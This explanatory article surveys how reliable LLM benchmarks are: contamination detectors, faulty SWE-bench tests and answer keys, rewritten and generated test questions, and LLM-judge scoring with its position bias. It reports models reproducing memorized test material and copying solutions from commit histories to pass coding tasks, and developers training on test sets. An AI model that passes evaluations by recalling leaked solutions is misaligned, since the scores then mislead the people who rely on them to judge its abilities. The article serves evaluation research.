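Detectors have done worse in more recent tests. Lau and colleagues tested them on 11 open models with known training data, scoring whole datasets instead of single texts. The AUC was 0.599 for Min-K% Prob and 0.585 for plain loss. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, Min-K% Prob detected only 13% of the datasets used in training.

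Newer detectors do better in some conditions. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran three of them on 25 models, and 201 of 335 results were correct. One, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect questions with similar ones that were definitely not in the model's training data. It was correct in 28 of 32 cases when both sets came from the same source. But a benchmark's training and test portions can differ slightly in style or difficulty, and the detector seems to flag such differences as contamination.

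OLMo 2 is an open model with published training data. Its developers trained it on GSM8K's training questions but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. LLM Dataset Inference flagged all three as seen, at all three model sizes. It got 12 of the 18 OLMo results right, while a detector that always returned "not seen" would have got 15 right.

CoDeC, another of the three, puts other items from the same dataset in front of each item. This usually helps a model predict unfamiliar text but can hurt its predictions of text it has memorized. CoDeC could distinguish large training sources from unrelated benchmarks. The more important distinction for a benchmark is between a dataset's training and test portions, and CoDeC gave these nearly the same scores on one dataset.

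Lau and colleagues adapted the same idea for models that return only text. They ask for the next token at 16 chosen positions in each document, with and without related documents in front, and count how often the extra text turns a correct guess wrong or the reverse. On their 11 models this gave an AUC of 0.952. That is impressive, but the models are small and mostly old, and the unseen datasets were all newer than the models, so the age of the text may have helped here too. They describe their results on closed commercial models as mainly exploratory, and nobody can check those results without the training data.

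A negative result may only mean that the audit was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the number of questions *m* that an audit needs:

m ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

Here α is the share of questions that leaked, and *e* is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. The formula assumes a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of finding the leak. If the scores follow a bell curve, an *e* of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64. With that *e* and 10% of the questions leaked, the audit needs about 2,500 questions. An audit of 500 questions would reliably find a leak only if at least about 22% of them had leaked. These numbers are only a guide, because Shihab and colleagues found the formula inaccurate for small audits and recommend simulating the test instead.

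| Method | Access to the model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | the training data itself | – |
| Min-K% Prob | token probabilities | texts of known status, to set a threshold |
| Average loss | token probabilities | new questions of the same kind |
| LLM Dataset Inference | token probabilities | similar questions the model has never seen |
| CoDeC | token probabilities | other items from the same dataset |
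| Lau and colleagues' method | text output | other items from the same dataset |
| Prompting the model to recite | text output | the original questions and answers |

For closed models, the clearest evidence of contamination so far comes from getting them to recite test material. OpenAI did this while auditing a coding benchmark, and the audit also found many faulty tests.

### Wrong keys and faulty tests

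The traditional way to find errors in an answer key is to have experts recheck the questions. A well-known example is MMLU-Redux, a set of MMLU questions that Gema and colleagues re-annotated. Land and Bikel (2026) report in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that Gema's team found enough errors to change how models ranked.

Coding benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key, and the tests can be wrong as well. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The model succeeds if its change passes the hidden tests that came with the project's own fix. OpenAI released the 500 tasks in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and scores on them became standard in model announcements.

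By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

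In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a detail that the bug report doesn't specify. One task requires a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the bug report doesn't mention. One report describes a single fault in a maths function, but the tests also cover two other faults that the project's developers fixed at the same time. A further 5.1% of tasks had other problems.

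The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, so it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 tasks this audit didn't cover probably have fewer flaws, since o3 usually solved them. Even so, 16% is well above the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier in its *SWE-bench Verified*. If the 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, barely more than the best model had already scored.

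Some models solved tasks they shouldn't have been able to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't requested in the bug report, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI then gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns per task to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce test material. All three reproduced details of some fixes or bug reports. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a bug report and its fix from the task's ID alone. Such output is much stronger evidence that a model trained on the test than a detector's score, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained as a result, and a model that fails to reproduce a task may still have trained on it. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more detailed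 test. Models get the bug report piece by piece, without the code, and researchers record whether they recall the affected files, the logic of the fix or the exact code.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public set), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026.

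*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because OpenAI also counts tasks as broken if their tests let incomplete fixes pass. The agents found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's figures drop to about 23% and 25%.

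### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

Having five or six engineers review each task is expensive. A cheaper way to find suspect questions is to check which models match the answer key on each one. If weak models tend to match it and strong models don't, the key may be wrong.

Item response theory, which comes from research on school and aptitude tests, makes this precise. In a simple version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

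P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The higher the discrimination, the more sharply the chance rises around that point. The next table applies the formula to three invented questions:

| Question | a | b | Weaker model (θ = −1) | Stronger model (θ = 1) |
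|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the models well | 2 | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| Low discrimination | 0.5 | 0 | 38% | 62% |
| Too easy for both | 2 | −3 | 98% | almost 100% |

Land and Bikel collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Four test LLM judges and reward models (models that score answers during training), and the other three cover maths and science. Land and Bikel used a version of the formula that also allows for guessing and for a ceiling, the chance that an extremely strong model matches the answer key. They fitted this formula to each question twice, once with the ceiling at 100% and once at zero, and flagged the question if the zero ceiling fitted better.

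Of the 200 most suspicious questions, leaving out those with no clear best answer, GPT-5.4 labelled 95% as having wrong keys. It did this by combining the judgments of several strong models, so a mistake that the models share would count as an error in the key. Land and Bikel didn't have human experts confirm the labels. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten best models gave a different answer from the key, reached 91.5%, and most teams could start there.

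Many of the errors came from earlier datasets. Benchmark designers often reuse old questions, and mistakes in GSM8K had spread to newer benchmarks this way. Other errors came from automatic labelling rules that favoured answers for fitting a format. In one pair, the answer labelled as better wrongly says that business etiquette in Japan expects women to take the lead in meetings.

Wrong labels can help detect contamination, because a model that hasn't been exposed to them is less likely to match them. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a leading reward model, matched 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel think either contamination or too much tuning towards the benchmark could explain this.

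Discrimination also depends on which models take the test. Land and Bikel left out 1,685 questions, or 8%, because every model apart from the reward models gave the same answer, usually the right one. Their models include one with 0.8 billion parameters, so the share would surely be larger among leading models alone. A benchmark is saturated when models give the same right answer to nearly all its questions. The scores then bunch near the top, and a handful of questions decides the ranking. On a test with 1,000 questions, scores of 97% and 98% differ by ten answers, which could easily be chance.

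Errors in the answer key also matter more as scores rise. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, a comparison between models scoring 40% and 60% is hardly affected, but those errors could account for most of the apparent mistakes of a model scoring 97%.

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) combines answer patterns on individual questions into a diagnosis of the whole benchmark, and flags questions for review without calling them defective. This caution is sensible because a very hard question can look like one with a wrong answer key if even the best models fail it. A leaked question will appear to be excellent at separating strong models from weak ones if only the strongest models have seen it.

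### What a failed check justifies

Dropping test items is reasonable when the fault is clear and unrelated to how well models perform. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. It estimates that dropping them would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Dropping faulty tasks is riskier when they were found by looking at failures. If a model scores 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and fails all 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, dropping those tasks raises its score to about 97%. Much of that increase may be fair, but OpenAI reviewed only tasks that a model often failed. The review would mostly have missed tasks with lax tests, which models pass too easily, so those tasks would still inflate the score. An evaluator who drops tasks should also review a sample of passes and publish the score with and without the dropped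 tasks.

An alarm from a contamination detector usually justifies a caveat at most. Min-K% Prob, for example, is too inaccurate to decide which questions to remove. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends recording what the auditors looked for, what access they had, how they calibrated the detector and checked for false alarms, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. If the detector finds nothing, the report should give the smallest leak the detector could have found.

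Replacing a test set makes sense when models can recite the solutions, when a large share of the tasks is broken or when the leading models all score near the top. Evaluators don't always agree on when to do it. Epoch AI marks SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed" but still publishes results for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. OpenAI's own recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted less than five months. Newly written sets such as GSM1k, a fresh counterpart to GSM8K, avoid old leaks but need the same checks for wrong answer keys and faulty tests.

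## Regenerating test questions and generating new ones

When a test set has leaked, evaluators can rewrite its questions or write new ones that test the same skill, so that memorized answers no longer help. But a changed question can be harder, less clear or wrong, and then the new score isn't comparable with the old one.

### One question, four ways

GSM8K has a question about James, who writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. It asks how many pages he writes in a year, and the answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. The table shows four ways to replace it. The question about Lee comes from GSM1k, slightly reworded, and the others are made up for illustration.

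| Operation | New question | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Two times each week, James sends a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends. How many pages does he write annually? | 624 | the original key |
| Changing the values | Amara writes a 4-page letter to 3 friends twice a week. How many pages does she write in a year? | 1,248 | a program computes it |
| Writing a new question | Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 when he sells. What price per share does he need? | $44 | the writer solves it and another person checks |
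| Asking a follow-up | Suppose James takes four weeks off. How does the total change, and why? | 576, with a reason | an LLM judge grades the reply |

Clean-Eval is a typical paraphrasing method. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as changing the sentence structure, replacing some words with synonyms, and translating the text into Chinese and back. The paraphrased question keeps the original answer, which is only safe if the meaning stays the same. If a synonym tool turned "twice a week" into "biweekly", a model could reasonably read that as every two weeks and answer 156.

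*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used templates to change the values in 100 GSM8K questions. For each question, an annotator marked the names and numbers that could vary, gave each a range, and added conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. A program checked that the original numbers met the conditions and gave the original answer, then filled each template with random values 50 times to make 5,000 questions. People reviewed ten samples per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right.

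Questions generated from the same template need the same reasoning steps, but the arithmetic can be harder. If a template lets James write up to 6 pages to each of 5 friends three times a week, his yearly total can reach 4,680 pages, and a model that multiplies without a calculator has more chances to make a mistake.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k without templates. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they had people write 2,108 questions without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K questions and wrote a new one with a set number of steps. After a first review, another person solved the question without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped it if the two answers differed. Only 1,419 questions passed both checks. A final audit left 1,375, and the researchers removed another 170 so that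 the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

They also tested whether the two sets were equally hard. People shown four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k picked out the odd one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. Of the four methods, this one matches the two sets most carefully, but writing questions by hand is expensive. Sun and colleagues note that GPQA's 448 expert questions cost over $120,000, or about $270 each.

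Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *KIEval*, turned benchmark questions into conversations. The method works as follows:

1. The judge model answers the benchmark's questions, and KIEval keeps only questions it gets right.
2. The model under test answers one of them.
3. Another model, the interactor, reads the answer and asks a follow-up question.
4. The model under test replies, and the judge grades the reply from 1 to 4 on accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness.
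5. The conversation continues for up to five rounds, unless the judge stops it because a reply is empty, off topic or made up.

The final score is a weighted average:

score = Σ sᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = e^(−i/n)

Here sᵢ is the grade in round *i* and *n* is the number of rounds. In a five-round conversation, the first reply counts 2.2 times as much as the last. Because the interactor responds to what each model wrote, two models can get quite different follow-ups, which may not be equally hard. Yu and colleagues warn that an LLM judge may not be enough for maths, so the question about James's weeks off would be a poor choice for KIEval. Their experiments used science, general knowledge and common-sense questions.

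### Building problems from graphs

The methods above all start from an existing question or an example of one. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, generate problems from scratch using directed acyclic graphs, which are networks of one-way links that never loop back. For arithmetic, the graph is a tree. The program gives each node at the bottom a random number from 1 to 10, and each node above it a random operation to apply to the nodes below. It then describes the nodes in words. A small tree might become:

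*a is 3, b is 2, c is 5 and d is 1. e is a times b. f is c minus d. g is e plus f. What is g?*

The program gets the answer, 10, by working up the tree. It also keeps the problem valid, for example by ruling out division by zero. To make problems harder, it adds layers, gives each node more inputs, or inserts extra links and irrelevant descriptions. Zhu and colleagues use the same approach for logic problems and for finding paths through a network.

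Random generation makes repeats unlikely. If each operation takes *w* inputs, the tree has *d* layers, and there are *k* possible operations and *n* possible numbers, the chance that two trees are identical is

P = 1 / (k^((w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1)) × n^(w^(d−1)))

With six operations, ten numbers, two inputs and four layers, this probability is 1/(6⁷ × 10⁸), or about 1 in 28 trillion. The paper gives about 10⁻¹⁵, which is smaller than its formula implies. With three layers, as in the example above, the probability is about 1 in 2 million.

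Generating new problems keeps a model from memorizing their answers in advance, but the model can still be trained on other problems from the same generator. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on DyVal problems, and the models improved on six existing benchmarks. A high DyVal score may therefore partly reflect practice with the format. DyVal's problems also read more like code than school maths. Some models with strong published scores, such as WizardMath-13B, did badly on them. This could be because contamination inflated the published scores or because the style was unfamiliar.

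### What happened to the scores

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new questions, while the leading models of early 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Even the models with large drops could answer new questions correctly. For example, Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got over half of GSM1k right.

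Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the drops came from memorization. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to drop more, but the relationship was modest (0.36, which the paper describes both as a rank correlation and as its square). One of the models with the largest drops, a maths model based on Mistral-7B, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems or solutions without using the test itself. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K questions, but their scores showed almost no drop.

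Mirzadeh and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from GSM-Symbolic, arguing that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. Besides changing the values, they made a version called GSM-NoOp that adds a clause they considered irrelevant. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Two of the models subtracted those five and answered 185 instead of 190.

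| Model | 100 original questions | New names and values | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

A few of the published figures look miscopied. For example, Gemma-7B and its chat version scored 50% and 33% on the original questions, but the paper gives both the same score (25.6%) and standard deviation on the new ones.

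The accuracy drops reported when questions are given new values have not held up well. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova and colleagues examined the example template printed in the GSM-Symbolic paper, a question about counting toys. The original total is 62, but the template only allows totals between 100 and 500, so it can't produce the original question. Using a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the estimated difference was 0.8 points, and its accuracy didn't drop at all. This is one template out of 100, but the estimates fit the results for both models.

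In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that a model that truly understands a question should get every version of it right, so any variation is a sign of weak reasoning. That is a fair standard for an ideal reasoner, but most people would also fail it, because they sometimes make mistakes when adding large numbers.

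Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*) reran the test on 20 of the original open models. They used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. Performance changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models. The new questions contained larger numbers overall, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for 4 of the 8.

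Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote code to do the arithmetic. Only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, had drops for which the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data. Because 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop reliably, a non-significant result doesn't prove that a model had none. But the results don't support a general claim about reasoning.

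The much larger drops from supposedly irrelevant clauses may have occurred partly because some of the clauses were relevant. *GSM-Symbolic* didn't release the questions with those clauses, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes a new set. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them irrelevant. For example, it rejected a clause saying that some of a player's baskets were later confirmed to be worth 2 points instead of 3. Across all 945 clauses, GPT-4o's score dropped about as much as in the original study. Across the 117, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 0 to 2 points, which could be chance.

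Many of the "errors" were therefore probably sensible readings of an unclear question. But the filter may exaggerate this, because a clause that GPT-5.5 easily recognizes as irrelevant is probably also easy for other models to ignore. When a second AI auditor kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, the drops still weren't significant.

### Whether rewriting works

A good rewrite should preserve a clean model's results and remove a contaminated model's advantage. Sun and colleagues measured both question by question. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after it trains on the original test.

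They tested 20 rewriting methods on five benchmarks with ten open models. They contaminated the models by training them on the benchmark, either once with 20,000 unrelated examples mixed in (mild) or three times with nothing else (intensive). The next table shows some of the results for MMLU. It gives the share of results that changed, which is 1 minus fidelity or resistance, so lower is better.

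| Rewriting method | Clean model, old and new question | New question, after mild contamination | New question, after intensive contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Synonyms | 6.5% | 11.2% | 14.1% |
| Clean-Eval | 11.9% | 11.4% | 13.9% |
| MPA | 31.4% | 9.9% | 11.1% |
| Analysis extension | 33.4% | 3.0% | 3.6% |

Clean-Eval's paraphrasing barely reduces the effect of contamination, which changed 11.4% of results on the paraphrased questions, compared with 11.8% on the originals. MPA, which combines six changes such as adding context and reordering options, does a little better but changes almost a third of an uncontaminated model's results. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve the questions' meaning significantly improved resistance to contamination on every benchmark it applied to.

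Analysis extension has a language model write a new question about the same concept. This nearly removes the effect of contamination, but it can change the task completely. For example, a question asking for the products of a chemical reaction became one asking how that reaction compares with others of its type. MPA can also make the original answer wrong, as it did when it turned a general question about the voting age into one about the United States.

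Low fidelity is not always a fault, however. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test and on a completely new set that is equally hard. If its results on the two sets are unrelated, they will match on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of question pairs, so the new set will have low fidelity even though it gives the right overall score. Fidelity is a useful test of a paraphrase, which should be the same question, but it is too strict for a set of new questions like GSM1k.

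The "clean" models also may not be free of contamination. Sun and colleagues chose them using three contamination detectors, including Min-K% Prob, which often misses leaks. This doubt doesn't apply to RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places that was released after the models.

KIEval's conversations gave a clearer result, at least for one small model. Yu and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 2 7B, two of them on the test questions from ARC-Challenge:

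| Training | ARC-Challenge accuracy | KIEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No test questions | 52.8% | 66.3 |
| Test questions added during chat training | 69.8% | 56.1 |
| Test questions added before chat training | 76.8% | 51.2 |

Cheating raised the benchmark score by up to 24 points but lowered the KIEval score by 10 to 15 points, probably because the training made the models worse at conversation. KIEval therefore exposes this kind of cheating, but it doesn't recover the score the model would have had without cheating.

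### How often generated questions are wrong

Language models now write many test questions, as in Kaleidoscope, which uses personas. Several 2026 projects report how many questions failed their checks. The figures vary greatly, partly because the projects count different things.

Error rates are lowest where the answer follows from a known structure. *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent* (2026) describes a benchmark whose builders wrote events in symbols and then had a model put them into words. People agreed with 98.25% of the generated answers, though they checked only four of the long scenarios. For *MIRROR* (2026), which tests whether models know their own limits, one of the researchers checked 420 items and disagreed with 42 of the automatic labels. The researcher counted only one as a true labelling error and attributed the rest to borderline cases or software misreading the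 answers.

Generated questions can be much worse when people don't check them. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of Icelandic tests, found fewer than half of the sampled items acceptable in one question-answering set generated by a language model. Another generated set, which people had corrected, was much better. Icelandic is a small language, so the problem may be less severe in English.

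Other projects generate far more questions than they need and discard most of them. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, started with 1,964 candidates and kept 287, or 15%. Its figures imply that about one in six of the questions that passed the automatic checks failed human review at first, so the automatic checks alone weren't enough. Human writers also produce many unusable questions. GSM1k lost a third of its questions by the end of the second solving stage.

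Stronger models seem to write fewer faulty questions. For *TS-Skill* (2026), a set of questions about time-series data, automatic checks flagged 41.6% of the questions from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 14.3% of those from GPT-5.4. However, not every flagged question is faulty, and different models may have checked the two sets.

Some generators make questions harder on purpose. In *MetaBench-Harness*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 repeatedly rewrite problems from the AIME, a US maths competition, and improve its own rewriting method. DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell from 90% to 32%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 83% to 14%.

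The system rewards questions that models get wrong and that separate two models' scores. A question with a wrong answer key can meet both criteria, so the result depends heavily on the filter for invalid questions. The choice of model to generate the questions may also affect the result. On a set of programming problems, the score of Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote the questions, stayed at about 84%, while GPT-5.4's fell from 59% to 29%. Claude's questions may be easier for Claude itself, or the reward for separating the two models may have caused the gap.

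### What a score drop can show

A drop from 90% to 32% would look like overwhelming evidence of memorization to someone who didn't know that the new questions were harder. Before drawing that conclusion from any drop, an evaluator has to rule out several other causes:

| Possible cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic | compare how many people solve in a fixed time; let models use a calculator |
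| Unfamiliar wording or format | DyVal's descriptions of nodes | try several wordings and prompts |
| Unclear questions or wrong answers | clauses that only seem irrelevant | have people solve the questions without seeing the key |
| Chance | a drop of a few points on 100 questions | compute a confidence interval that groups versions of the same question |

The most useful comparison is with a model of similar ability that can't have seen the original test. Suppose a suspect model falls from 85% to 75%, while the clean model falls from 82% to 76%. The new questions are probably about 6 points harder, which leaves 4 points that memorization might explain. The average-loss test uses similar logic when it compares old questions with new ones.

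Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and found little difference between the two sets. But both models are so bad at maths that a difference could hardly have shown up. Suitable clean models are now even harder to find, because almost every strong model is newer than the popular benchmarks.

A score that doesn't drop is also weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized the old questions. A strong model may have memorized them and still be able to solve the new ones. If the new questions are only light paraphrases, a weaker model may keep its unfair advantage, as the contaminated models did with Clean-Eval.

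## How an LLM judge turns answers into scores and rankings

Most open-ended tests now use an LLM judge to grade answers. The final score depends on the judge model, its prompt, how a program extracts the verdict from the judge's reply, and the formula that combines many verdicts into one number.

### One judge call

In a pairwise call, the judge gets the user's question and two answers. The MT-Bench prompt, which Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reused for a panel of judges, tells the judge to be impartial, explain its choice briefly and end with A or B in double square brackets. The program around the judge does the rest. In a code example from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), it works like this:

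1. Choose at random which answer comes first.
2. Put the question and both answers into the prompt and send it to the judge.
3. Read the winner from the judge's reply, which should be in a fixed format (JSON).
4. If the answers were in swapped order, switch the winner back.

The prompt can also include a rubric and a reference answer, but a judge may not use the reference as intended. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 only whether an answer contained the reference. On one set of questions, GPT-4 agreed with people less closely than three smaller models did, and the researchers suspected that it was relying on its own knowledge. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its agreement with people (kappa) from 0.63 to 0.73. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 perform much worse, so a prompt tuned for one judge may not suit another.

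Judges don't always follow the output format, so the program also needs a rule for replies it can't read. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the last. But their program counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for A and didn't record how often this happened, so some of the gain may have come from later replies that the program could read.

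The main benchmarks with LLM judges use quite different protocols:

| | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 805 | 750 | 80, with two turns each |
| Baseline model | GPT-4 Turbo | o3-mini, or Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | none for grades |
| Judge's output | one letter, weighted by its probability | one of five verdicts, after writing its own answer | a grade from 1 to 10 |
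| Final score | win rate, adjusted for length | win rate, adjusted for length and formatting | average grade |

If AlpacaEval's judge gives a 70% probability to the letter that labels the tested model's answer, the model gets 0.7 of a win. In Arena-Hard, the judge uses its own answer as a reference, so it may misjudge responses to questions that it gets wrong.

MT-Bench's grades come from direct scoring, so the judge never compares two answers shown in a particular order. But the order of the criteria in the rubric can still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering them changed which answer ranked first on 15–41% of prompts.

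By default, JudgeArena combines direct scoring with pairwise comparison. The judge scores both answers from 0 to 10, so the result shows which answer won and by how much.

### From scores to ratings

JudgeArena turns the two scores into a preference with this formula:

preference for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (A's score − B's score)))

If A gets 8 and B gets 5, the preference for A is 1/(1 + e^(−0.9)) = 0.71. The factor of 0.3 keeps the preference closer to 0.5. With a factor of 1, the same scores would give 0.95.

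| Scores for A and B | Preference for A | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 and 9 | 0.57 | 52 |
| 8 and 5 | 0.71 | 156 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.94 | 469 |

The last column comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that ranks competitors from the results of pairwise contests. It gives each model a single strength, *s*, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

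A program then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Suppose A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 in both cases, so the model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if the two were never compared directly.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the strengths on a more familiar scale. One unit of strength equals 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 points, so a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In the example with scores of 8 and 5, the gap is 0.9 × 173.7 = 156 points. The original Elo method updates the ratings after every game, so they depend on the order of the games. Chatbot Arena therefore uses Bradley-Terry to get more stable ratings, as Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) note in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. Many people still call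 the results Elo ratings.

JudgeArena can use its preferences directly in the Bradley-Terry model. A preference of 0.71 counts as 0.71 of a win for A and 0.29 of a win for B. A hard verdict would count it as a full win for A, just as if A had scored 10 and B had scored 1. If A scores one point more than B on every question, hard verdicts count every question as a win for A, and the estimated gap between their ratings grows without limit. With preferences, the gap is 52 points.

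Lushtaku and colleagues tested this method on 2,000 battles from Chatbot Arena's public data, covering 20 models. They replaced the human votes with verdicts from Gemma 4 31B, an open model. The resulting ratings differed from those based on human votes by 54 points on average, and the error was significantly larger when they converted the same judge's scores to hard verdicts. This is probably partly because human votes are noisy, so even a much better model loses fairly often. Hard verdicts from a more consistent judge would spread the ratings too far apart.

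An error of 54 points is about the difference between an even match and a 58% win rate. Estimates with that error can show a developer roughly where a new model would rank without entering it in a live arena, but they cannot separate models with similar ratings.

### Position bias

LLM judges often pick a different winner when the same two answers are shown in the opposite order. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of science articles from the Guardian. Swapping the summaries flipped 24–53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In Awuni, Achenie and colleagues' *Who Judges Matters* (2026), four older open models reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs. A judge choosing at random would reverse only 50%, so position must have influenced at least some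 of these models' verdicts.

Stronger judges have lower flip rates. Yang, Hou and Yang found rates of 32% for the smallest judge they tested and 12–15% for MiniMax's recent models.

A judge's preferred position can change with the prompt's layout. This complicates one explanation for position bias, which is that language models pay more attention to some parts of a prompt, especially the beginning. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. The summary next to the article had the advantage in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

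Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. The evidence is mixed, because the pairs with flipped verdicts were hardly more similar than the others. Some judges very strongly favor one position on a given task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary was shown second in both orders 794 times, and whichever was shown first only once.

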